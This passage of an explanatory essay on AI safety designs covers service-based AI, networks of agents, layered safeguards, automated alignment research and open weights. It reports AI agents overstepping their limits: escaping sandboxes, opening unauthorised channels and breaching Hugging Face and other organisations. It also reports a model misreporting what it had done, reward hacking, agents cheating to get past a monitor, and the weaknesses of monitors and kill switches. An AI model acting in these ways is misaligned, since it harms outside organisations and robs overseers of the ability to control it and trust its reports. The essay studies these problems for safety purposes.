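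This goes further than Karnofsky's tool AI, because some of the systems act. The protection is that the agents carrying out the plan did not choose it. The plan must also be written in a form another system can follow, which gives people a chance to read it. Drexler suggested rejecting plans that were poorly explained. He thought the model suited long projects that need many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and saw little reason to use it for driving or board games.

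One reader of the post doubted that choosing among finished plans gives people much control over what the plans contain. Even a choice from four billion plans would convey only about 32 bits, or four bytes, of information about what they want. A detailed plan contains thousands of bytes, so the model determines nearly all of its content. The reader suggested having the model offer two drafts at a time and use each choice to write the next pair. Twenty such choices convey as much information as a single choice among a million plans, and take far less reading.

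Another reader objected that people could also give a single agent a budget and a deadline. That is true, so the case for an open agency depends on separating the roles. Separating them gives people more places to catch a bad plan, if the system checking it can detect faults that the planner missed.

### Whether the services would stay separate

Ngo thought Drexler faced a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. He doubted that many tasks divide neatly. To write his essay, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise that impression as he went. He couldn't see how one service would hold the impression while another wrote the sentences. He also expected services that need the same abilities to merge, because merging would be more efficient.

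Shah agreed that services would come first but expected integrated systems to overtake them at one task after another. Drexler replied that broad capability covers many tasks that have little information to share with each other. For example, a system that plans the synthesis of a drug gains almost nothing from a direct link to one that reads ancient Greek. Shah suspected that few links seem useful only because human minds are limited, and warned that every added link would make the services harder to inspect. For instance, if the design and toxicity services exchanged long lists of internal numbers instead of named compounds, the chemists could no longer read what passed between them.

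Someone also has to decide which services to use and in what order. In the drug project the ministry decides, but Ngo pointed out that developers might train an overseer service to do it. An overseer would need broad knowledge and might have to follow a plan for months, so it would be hard to keep its task small. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into services as well, which only works if the overseer's work can be divided.

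Competition might remove people from decision-making even if the services remain separate. Ngo imagined a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI system's advice. The owners then have no reason to keep her, and may tell the system to maximise shareholder value, a goal with no end point. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it a more relevant threat than the others. But he thought the pressure to hand over strategic decisions was fairly weak, since such decisions seldom need an instant answer and people can evaluate the advice. He expected much stronger pressure in fast tactical work, on battlefields and in markets.

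A developer in a hurry could skip the overseer and connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out. Shah thought even this arrangement offered some safety, because people could read the plans as they passed between the two. But the developer might never read them. Drexler listed this kind of risk himself, and warned that services could empower bad actors and help people build dangerous agents.

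Drexler answered that AI security services could contain such agents, as long as people prepared the defences first. Critics asked how people would have time to prepare if anyone could assemble an agent as soon as the services existed. In 2019 Drexler could reply that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of services. By 2023 he accepted that language models had significantly weakened this argument, and that people would probably build general agents even though services had made them less valuable.

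Ngo still thought that a superintelligent collection of services would be much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a single agent. But he concluded that technical research should concentrate on agents even if services are safer, because a small proportional cut to the larger risk could reduce total risk more. For example, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes four and a half.

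### AGI from a network of limited agents

Drexler hoped that people would deliberately divide general capability into services. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider the possibility that AGI could arise from a network of less general agents without anyone intending it. They call this a patchwork AGI.

For example, several agents could together produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent divides up the work, a second finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse them. The first agent then combines the results. With enough agents and enough different skills, the network might be able to do most kinds of cognitive work. This could happen gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduced a better program for assigning tasks. Standard protocols make it more likely because they make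 it easier for agents to find and call one another.

Developers could easily miss general capability emerging from a group of agents, since they usually test one system at a time. Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and how quickly new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They also propose looking for clusters of agents that exchange large amounts of data over long periods, which might be the core of a general system.

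The network might also have aims that none of its members has. Drexler argued that a system of competing services need not behave like a single agent with a single goal. Tomašev and colleagues compare groups of agents to corporations, which can act on beliefs and motives that differ from those of their staff. Both views can be right about different networks. Two rival toxicity services may check each other, while fifty agents that share a budget and a sales target may behave much like a company.

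Testing each agent separately would not show which kind of network it is. Suppose each of those fifty agents may spend up to $1,000 without approval. Together they could spend $50,000 on a purchase that nobody approved, without any of them breaking the rule.

The proposed safeguards for the network have four layers: the design of the market in which agents trade, basic safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The market would operate in a sandbox cut off from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data through approved channels, and people would check their code, payments and messages before they affected anything outside.

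*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) explains that a sandbox's boundary can be more or less permeable. A completely permeable sandbox lets agents take part in the ordinary economy, which is the default. A sealed one is safer, but its agents can't deliver anything outside it, so it suits testing better than everyday work. High-risk industries might require agents to be tested in a sealed sandbox first. Once agents are doing useful work, human checks would slow them down, and companies would have the same reasons to drop those checks as to drop any other review.

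Monitoring of whole networks is at an early stage. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) sets out a detailed design for governing an economy of agents, but acknowledges that the design can't detect an emerging patchwork AGI. The design monitors individual agents and unusual dealings between pairs of them, but not the network as a whole, so it would miss a group in which every agent and every pair looked normal.

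The patchwork AGI remains a hypothesis. Tomašev and colleagues supported it partly by observing that no single model had all the necessary skills, and that most models could only complete software tasks shorter than three hours. Within months, the leading models could complete longer tasks, which makes it more likely that AGI would first appear in a single system. The safeguards could still be useful then, because that system would probably work alongside many others.

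### One model in every role

Drexler's report came out just before large language models changed how companies build AI services. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* explains the change with invented prices. If each task needs its own system, and each system costs $1 trillion to train, automating 100 tasks costs $100 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion to train and $1 billion to adapt to each task, the same 100 tasks cost about $1.1 trillion. Most services are therefore likely to be built on a few base models, and a fault in a base model may reappear in every service built on it.

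Companies still have a reason to specialise, since a smaller model costs less to run. But in many products of 2026 one general model does everything. An ordinary program calls the model repeatedly and asks it to plan, use a tool, and then criticise the result. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes this kind of loop and concludes that self-criticism alone doesn't guarantee safety. A weak model writes poor criticism, and the loop can reinforce a bias instead of correcting it.

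Drexler wrote that the open agency model describes roles and relationships, and that large models could in principle fill any or all of the roles. The roles would then remain separate in the design, but the checks may not be independent.

Suppose a model drafts trial plans that contain 1,000 flaws in total. It can't detect 50 of them, and it catches 95% of the rest each time it checks. After it checks its own drafts, about 98 flaws remain, including the 50 it can't detect. If a second copy of the model then reviews the plans, about 52 remain, even if its misses among the detectable flaws are independent of the first copy's. If a different model that catches 90% of flaws of every kind reviews the plans instead, about 10 remain. Either reviewer would catch about 90% of the original 1,000 flaws in a test, but the second copy does much worse in practice because the first has already removed most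 of the flaws that the second can detect.

Copies may also cooperate more easily. Tomašev and colleagues count this as an advantage when agents share a base model, because it reduces misalignment within the group. But it is a problem when one agent is supposed to expose another's mistakes, and it weakens their proposal, which relies on the layers of defence failing for largely different reasons.

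Drexler argued in comments that adding more actors makes collusion harder, and that deliberately making AI systems different can almost guarantee that they fail to cooperate against people. Developers can vary the models' training, instructions and information, and can prevent them from remembering earlier exchanges. One reader of *The Open Agency Model* suggested comparing the answers of 10 to 20 systems with little shared background, and estimated that this would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware. Such variety may be hard to achieve, because only a few companies can afford to train the best base models and they use much of the same public text.

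Developers can measure part of the problem by giving two reviewers the same set of known flaws. If each misses 10% and their mistakes are independent, about 1% of the flaws should get past both reviewers. If 6% get past both, the reviewers share a weakness, and adding more reviewers of the same kind will not remove it.

Limits on what each role can do are more reliable, because they don't depend on the model's judgment. If the software that places orders accepts only compounds a chemist has approved, a copy of the model in the purchasing role can't order anything else, even if it agrees with the copy that wrote the plan. But the chemist's approval protects patients only if she can recognise a bad compound when every service recommends it.

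## Building agents and keeping them under control

The chemist in the last example still approves each compound. Developers of general agents give up that approval for most steps and rely on the agent's behaviour and the limits placed on it. Gwern argued that customers will pay for this autonomy, and some developers and researchers also think that agents can reduce risk.

### Why an agent might be safer

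Bostrom thought an oracle would offer little protection against foolish use. An agent trained to refuse harmful work could offer more. Someone who wants to make a poison can split the job into harmless-looking questions and assemble the answers himself, but an agent doing the whole job would have to see most of it. Training can produce such refusals, as Thorstad found when GPT-4o rejected the plan to give everyone tumours. However, chatbots can refuse too, and the user could divide the work among several agents. A system that can refuse a bad order might also refuse a good one, such as an order to stop.

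Agents can also respond to attacks faster than people. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If someone breaks into a hospital's computers at three in the morning, a tool can only display a warning until an engineer wakes up, while an agent can disconnect the infected machine within seconds. This is a good argument for giving a system the power to disconnect machines, but a weaker one for a general agent, since the hospital's defender doesn't need to be able to do anything else.

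Another argument for building agents is that they could speed up alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, say that the field is held back because it has far more promising ideas than people to test them. Their agents worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and they report that the agents did better than human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) argues that models already help to develop their successors, so alignment research may need similar help to keep up. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests using agents for a huge amount of experimental work, including tests of the methods people would use to check later agents.

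The last argument is that someone will build agents anyway. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that people will give goals to systems that lack them and remove humans from any process where humans no longer contribute. He means this as a warning that people may gradually lose power, but if he is right, careful developers also have a reason to find out how agents fail before careless developers do.

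OpenAI makes a similar case from experience in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It let some employees use a model trained for long tasks, saw failures that its earlier tests had missed, and paused access. It turned those failures into new tests and found that models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. It then restored limited access with closer monitoring.

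This way of learning works only while people can notice the failures and recover from them. The argument that others will build agents anyway can also be self-fulfilling, since each developer that acts on it gives the others the same excuse. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should keep some human control, because the risks grow as users give it up.

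### Layers of protection

Developers don't expect any single safeguard to hold. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes several layers of protection and three stages at which it uses them: research, use by its own employees, and release to the public. During research, when it knows least about how a model will behave, OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring and sandboxes. Employees and customers then give the model access to the internet, messages and code while OpenAI loosens the limits that depend least on the model's behaviour, so more depends on how the model behaves.

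**Training.** In reinforcement learning, a model may find a way to earn reward without doing what its developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent rewarded for making a program pass its tests might delete the tests. If it still gets the reward, training makes such tricks more likely. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends using agents and people to find faulty training tasks, and penalising models that exploit them. It also recommends tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, because a model that can tell might behave well only during tests.

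OpenAI would also hide a model's written reasoning from the automatic graders that assign rewards. If graders penalized a model for writing that it planned to cheat, it could learn to cheat without writing about it, and its monitors would lose some of their best evidence.

**Permissions.** Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend letting an agent propose actions while separate software decides whether to allow them. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones would need a person's confirmation, and high-risk ones would need an independent check. The health ministry's agent might reorder gloves by itself, ask a pharmacist before buying a controlled drug, and wait for the regulator before starting a trial. For the most dangerous steps, the agent would again be close to a tool, and would depend on careful reviewers just as a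 tool does. They warn about "fictional human oversight", where reviewers keep their title but lack the time, evidence or authority to object.

The separate software matters because a model may confuse the material it reads with its instructions. An attacker can exploit this by hiding an instruction in a web page or email, which is called prompt injection. If the model follows the hidden instruction, the separate software can still block the action.

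OpenAI tests its sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models try to escape from them. This already uses agents for safety, and it can find weaknesses that human testers would miss. But it shows only that those models failed to escape, and a later one may succeed.

**Monitoring.** OpenAI's monitors inspect activity inside the model each time it produces a token, roughly a word or part of one. Automated investigators then examine anything suspicious, including the model's actions and any available reasoning. Help Net Security reports that this adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. In August 2026, OpenAI set a goal of raising an alert within 30 minutes of a concern emerging. If the staff who receive an alert about a critical security boundary can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work.

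**Staged release.** OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Good behaviour at one stage is useful evidence, but Kasneci and Kasneci caution that it may not carry over to settings with different tools, incentives or monitoring. For example, an agent that never misused a practice email account might still misuse a real one.

**Safety cases.** *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, extends the idea to training. It says developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models, because an agent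 can already act, and so do damage, while it is being trained.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by Bu Shuqing, describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. The team running the training writes the case for the run, and a colleague looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, then review both documents, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. After a serious incident, the company should investigate the cause and publish its findings.

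Because the vetoes are individual, one worried executive can stop a run. But the executives all work for a company that profits from finishing the run, so outside auditors may be harder to persuade. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

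### Agents that do alignment research

The best evidence that agents can improve safety comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The study used agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in much smaller models. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the model, and the other agents could read the result and build on it.

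A method is scored by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closes. If a model is honest in 60% of tests and training raises this to 90%, the method has closed three-quarters of the gap. Each failure had three to five sets of tests, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the results, which penalises uneven improvement. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps would score about 43%, rather than the ordinary average of 63%. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that significantly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

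| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, says things it has represented as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
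| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on tests the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in Petri, a program that simulates hostile conversations. These results make it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to pass particular tests.

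The comparison with people is less conclusive. Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, to spend up to eight hours developing a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of work on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas as the agents did, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also note that the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If the scores of 150 equally good methods varied by chance with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the best would score about eight points above the average.

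How far the agents outperform people also depends on which human result they are compared with. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human proposals closed an average of 20%. This compares the agents' best methods with the average human proposal, and the agents did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose the tests, agents should search for promising methods, and people should refine what the agents find.

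They also ran a test closer to how companies might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, before that model had received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is weaker evidence than the main experiment, because the agents were trying to improve the same Petri score that measured their success.

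Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Other agents copied the format of a test or tried to disguise a forbidden method to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the paper reports came from cheating. But the monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues say the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so agents that did try hard would test the monitor better.

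Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that alignment research is especially hard to automate where there is no objective test of the work. People then have to judge it, and the remaining mistakes may be ones that reviewers miss and other copies of the model repeat. This could lead to a confident but wrong safety assessment, even if no agent intended to deceive anyone.

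Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is too new or rare to have a test. Automated research should therefore help most with failures that people already know how to measure. People did not know how to measure the failures that made OpenAI pause its long-running model until somebody had seen them happen.

### Unauthorised actions in 2026

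In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the agents were taking part in an internal cybersecurity evaluation with reduced safeguards. They got past restrictions meant to cut them off from the internet, set up unauthorised communication channels and gained access to Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

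Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, in incidents going back to April. Malicious software from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

We can't calculate a rate from these cases because nobody has published how many similar evaluations ended without trouble. AISI does report a total of 122 runs, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. If those actions had been spread at random, they would have affected about 18 runs. Either some tasks provoked this behaviour, or an agent that had taken one unsanctioned action became more likely to take another. In either case, it would make sense to stop a run at the first violation.

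Stopping a run can be harder than detecting a problem. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got past its internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. According to Infobae's *OpenAI creó un sistema para frenar a sus modelos de IA* (2026), the chatbot first replied at 9:50, a monitor raised its highest alert at 10:02, a person acknowledged the alert at 10:05, and someone stopped the run manually at 12:34. If OpenAI's August rule applied to this run, staff should have paused it by about 10:35 unless they had found that the alert was false.

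NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the automatic stop had failed, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The monitor took 12 minutes to respond and the people took more than two hours, which supports the claim that machines respond faster, but the failed stop shows that automatic controls can also fail.

OpenAI described its remedy in *Control Room*, published in November. Every research job now has an identification number, and the program that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission before producing each response. When a person or monitor orders a stop, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds, even if the job itself doesn't comply. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests, and OpenAI had already applied this setting to research on its most advanced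 models.

With Control Room, someone who ordered a stop when they acknowledged the September alert could have ended the run within 16 minutes of the first outside reply, instead of 2 hours 44 minutes. The system would not have shortened the 12 minutes before the alert, and someone would still have had to decide whether to stop the run. It also can't undo what an agent has already done, such as sending a file. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent tests of the system.

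### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason: early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its sandboxes and extend monitoring.

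After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. In November, OpenAI said that advanced training should have no live internet access, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

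The company also cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it was more likely to press on without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model was not involved in the September pause. The company hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later releases.

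The cancellation is better evidence for staged release than the pauses, because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests before customers had the model, whereas the pauses came after agents had acted outside their limits. The pauses do show that a company can stop profitable work, at least briefly. Mowshowitz welcomed the cancellation but expected this kind of misconduct to keep happening.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents. It also describes a post in which OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system might escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people could understand. They also say that more capable models are harder to monitor. If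 so, the safety case for agents weakens as agents become more capable, unless the methods for checking them improve at least as fast.

### Which failures a tool would have prevented

An agent can get access it should not have because isolation or permissions failed, or it can use its access in a way its developers did not allow, which is a failure of conduct. Both kinds of failure contributed to the Hugging Face breach. Better isolation would have kept the agents away from the company, and agents that respected their limits would not have attacked it even with an open connection. The September incident also involved both kinds, followed by a failure to stop the run.

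Anthropic's three breaches were more clearly failures of isolation, because the evaluations were misconfigured. An agent told to attack a practice target may do what its developers asked and still break into a real company if they connect it to the wrong machine. Its conduct is at fault only to the extent that it had signs the target was real. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of bad conduct, since OpenAI rejected it for its behaviour rather than for an escape.

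With a tool that could only display answers, the breaches would not have happened unless a person had carried out the attack. Such a tool also could not have exceeded its permission to act, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. But a tool could still give its user a false account of its work, and a malicious user could still follow its instructions for breaking into a company. The September case is less clear, because the model used its connection to ask for information. Many products considered tools can search the internet and could do the same.

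The known breaches also happened while developers were training or testing agents, before any customer was involved, so requiring customers to approve each action would not have prevented them. To prevent them, a company would have had to stop training agents to act, or at least stop testing how well they attack computers. Without those tests, the company would know less about how well a model could help an attacker.

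The incidents give some support to the theory of instrumental convergence. METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, so they apparently sought access because it would help with an assigned task. This does not show that they would go on to disempower humanity, and the cybersecurity evaluations were unusually likely to produce attacks. OpenAI drew the narrower conclusion that it should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models.

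OpenAI could pause the models and later add Control Room because it ran them on computers it controlled. If an agent had copied a model to someone else's computer, Control Room could not have stopped that copy.

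## Spreading AI development and defence across many hands

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, deliberately gives up the power to stop every copy. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and change the model. People who favour open weights and other forms of decentralised development accept that loss because they worry at least as much about whoever would otherwise have that power.

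### Who can stop a decentralised system

Many parties can share at least five things, and each has a different effect on who can stop a system.

| What many parties share | Example | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| Training hardware | Owners on three continents lend computers to one training run | Each owner can withdraw, but only the organisers can end the run at once |
| Weights | Anyone can download the finished model | Each person can stop their own copy, and nobody can stop them all |
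| The right to modify | Customers retrain a model for their own work | The company, if the model stays on its computers; otherwise, whoever runs the changed version |
| Everyday use | Millions of people use one company's chatbot | The company, or a government that can give it orders |
| Defence | Every hospital filters its own air and repairs its own software | Nobody stops the system this way, but each hospital can block some of the harm |

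Widespread use alone does little to decentralise control of an AI model, just as Google controls Google Maps however many people use it. Nor does training a model in many places, since a company that trains one across ten of its own data centres still makes every decision. By contrast, the export control order that cut off Claude Fable 5 would not have stopped people from running a model they had already downloaded. That is useful if such an order is mistaken but dangerous if it is justified.

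Some control over how a model is used remains after its developer publishes the weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can run an open model on their own computer, on a rented cloud server or through a specialist hosting company. The hosting company knows which models its customers use, so it could help the developer block some kinds of misuse. The largest models need more hardware than most people own, so this could be a significant check on their use.

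### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin set out his programme, d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He thinks technology has done far more good than harm and that even a decade's delay would do great harm. But he also thinks the direction of progress matters, not only its speed, and that the pursuit of profit won't automatically lead in the right direction. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. "Differential" means that people should speed up some technologies more than others.

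The programme depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easily an attacker can do harm compared with how easily others can prevent or contain it. Buterin's favourite example is Switzerland, where mountains make invasion difficult and the regions hold much of the power. He argues that free and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy, and that people are more likely to end up under the rule of the strongest where attack is easy. Better defence would therefore reduce both the number of victims and the need for a powerful central authority.

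He describes four kinds of defence. Physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, such as the satellite internet that kept Ukraine connected during the war. Biological defence includes air filters, waste water tests for new viruses, and vaccines that local facilities can make from published instructions. Cyber defence, which includes secure chips and cryptography, covers attacks where people readily agree who the attacker is. Information defence covers disputes where they don't agree. His example is Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on Twitter (now X) when users from across the political spectrum approve them.

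*d/acc: one year later* (2025) describes an imagined pandemic in 2042 that these defences stop. Air filters have already slowed the virus, and about 60% of people wear masks or stay at home when a cheap test indicates that they should. An example with invented numbers shows why both measures might be necessary. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. Filters alone might halve this to 1.5, and if 60% of infected people stayed at home and infected nobody, that alone would reduce the average to 1.2. The outbreak would still grow in either case. With both measures the average is 0.6, so 100 cases lead to fewer than one new case in the tenth round of infection. These defences don't require anyone to decide who may own a dangerous technology, and they work whether the virus came from an animal, a terrorist or a government laboratory.

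Buterin includes the government laboratory because he thinks central institutions are often a source of risk. He notes that research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid pandemic, though its origin remains disputed, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He considers militaries the most likely cause of a superintelligence disaster, and expects governments to exempt them from AI safety rules. He also fears that AI could let a tiny elite watch and control a whole country, because the elite would need fewer officials and soldiers to cooperate.

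*d/acc: one year later* considers what happens when people drop one part of the programme. If they decentralise and accelerate without favouring defence, they may avoid a dictatorship at first but live with a constant risk of catastrophe. Somebody may then offer protection and take permanent control. If they accelerate defence but centralise it, they have little protection when the centre makes a mistake or abuses its power. If they decentralise defence but try to slow technology down, they lose its benefits and leave an advantage to anyone who secretly continues. Buterin accepts that restraint can work for a time, citing the limited spread of nuclear weapons.

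He doesn't want decentralisation to mean millions of independent agents. He recommends building AI as tools instead of "highly autonomous agents", and later connecting people and machines more closely, perhaps through brain implants. Although he advocates decentralisation, he doubts that many separate superintelligent systems would keep one another in check. Ethereum's developers try to prevent any one program from running more than half of the network, and the leading program's share fell from over 70% to under 45% only because people worked to reduce it. He expects a balance among superintelligences to be even less stable, since the strongest might improve itself and pull ahead. His programme therefore combines tool AI with distributed defence.

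### The case for open weights

Open weights let outsiders examine a model without asking its developer's permission. Some research on how models work inside requires the weights, and scientists can't repeat an experiment on a closed model once the company has withdrawn it. Outsiders can also test a developer's safety claims. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) add in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that some commercial services don't show a safety filter's confidence score for each decision, so customers can't properly compare it with other filters. However, weights don't reveal a model's training data. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that researchers also need this data to trace the source of a bias or check whether it included the test questions.

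The second benefit is local control. A hospital can run an open model in its own building, keep patients' records there, and retrain the model for a language a large company has ignored. It can also choose when to install updates. The developer of a closed model can change the model's behaviour overnight, and its staff decide which outputs to allow for all users.

The third benefit is that no single owner can withdraw an open model or exploit everyone who depends on it. Kapoor and colleagues also hope that different users will adapt open models in different ways, so that fewer systems fail together. They compare the risk of depending on one model to the Meltdown and Spectre flaws, which affected computers around the world because so many used similar processors. But models adapted from the same open model may still share its flaws.

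François and colleagues compare open AI to open security software. They quote the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which reported a general consensus among security experts that publishing such tools helps defenders more than attackers, partly because many attackers will get the tools anyway. The François report came out of a meeting of more than 45 experts, many from organisations that build or promote open AI. Decades of experience support the argument about security tools, but those tools could not learn to carry out a whole attack, and nobody can yet say whether publishing models that can would also help defenders more.

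### How much risk a release adds

An open model may explain how a virus spreads, but so does a library. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, the extra harm that an open release causes beyond what people could already do with closed models, the internet or other technology. Their test has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
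3. Establish how well existing defences work.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Suppose criminals break into 50 clinics a year with existing tools, and would break into 80 with the help of a new open model. The release adds 30 break-ins compared with existing tools, but only 10 if criminals could have used a closed model to break into 70. If clinics can also use the open model to find and repair their own weaknesses, the total might fall to 40, and the release would have made them safer. People who disagree about open weights may simply be using different baselines.

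Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They judged that open models at the time added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had similar tools and defenders could use the models too. They concluded the opposite about faked sexual images of real people, where open models had already caused clear harm and no good defence was available. The finding about software flaws covers only the models of early 2024, and by July 2026 agents could break into a real company during a test.

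Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers that nobody has thought of, and that they leave out the possibility of an AI takeover. The choice of baseline can also hide a gradual increase in attacks. If ten releases each allow 10% more attacks than the one before, each increase looks modest, but together they multiply the number of attacks by about 2.6.

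Two of the same researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue more broadly for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They favour preparing society to limit damage and recover from it over policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. One leak can defeat those policies. If five companies hold a dangerous model and each has a 5% chance of losing it in any year, the chance of at least one leak within five years is about 72% (1 − 0.95²⁵). Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model often can't detect misuse. A request for a persuasive email to customers may come from a shop or a fraudster, but the email provider can see where the message goes and the bank can see what happens to the money.

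Their confidence in resilience depends partly on their expectation that AI will transform society over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. If dangerous abilities would otherwise spread within months, a policy that delays them could be worthwhile even if it eventually fails.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A company that finds a dangerous fault in a closed model can correct it for every user or withdraw the model. With an open model, the company can publish a correction and remove its own download page, but other people may ignore the correction and share the old version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a central difference between open and closed models. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models, so the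 warning comes partly from a developer that stricter rules would burden.

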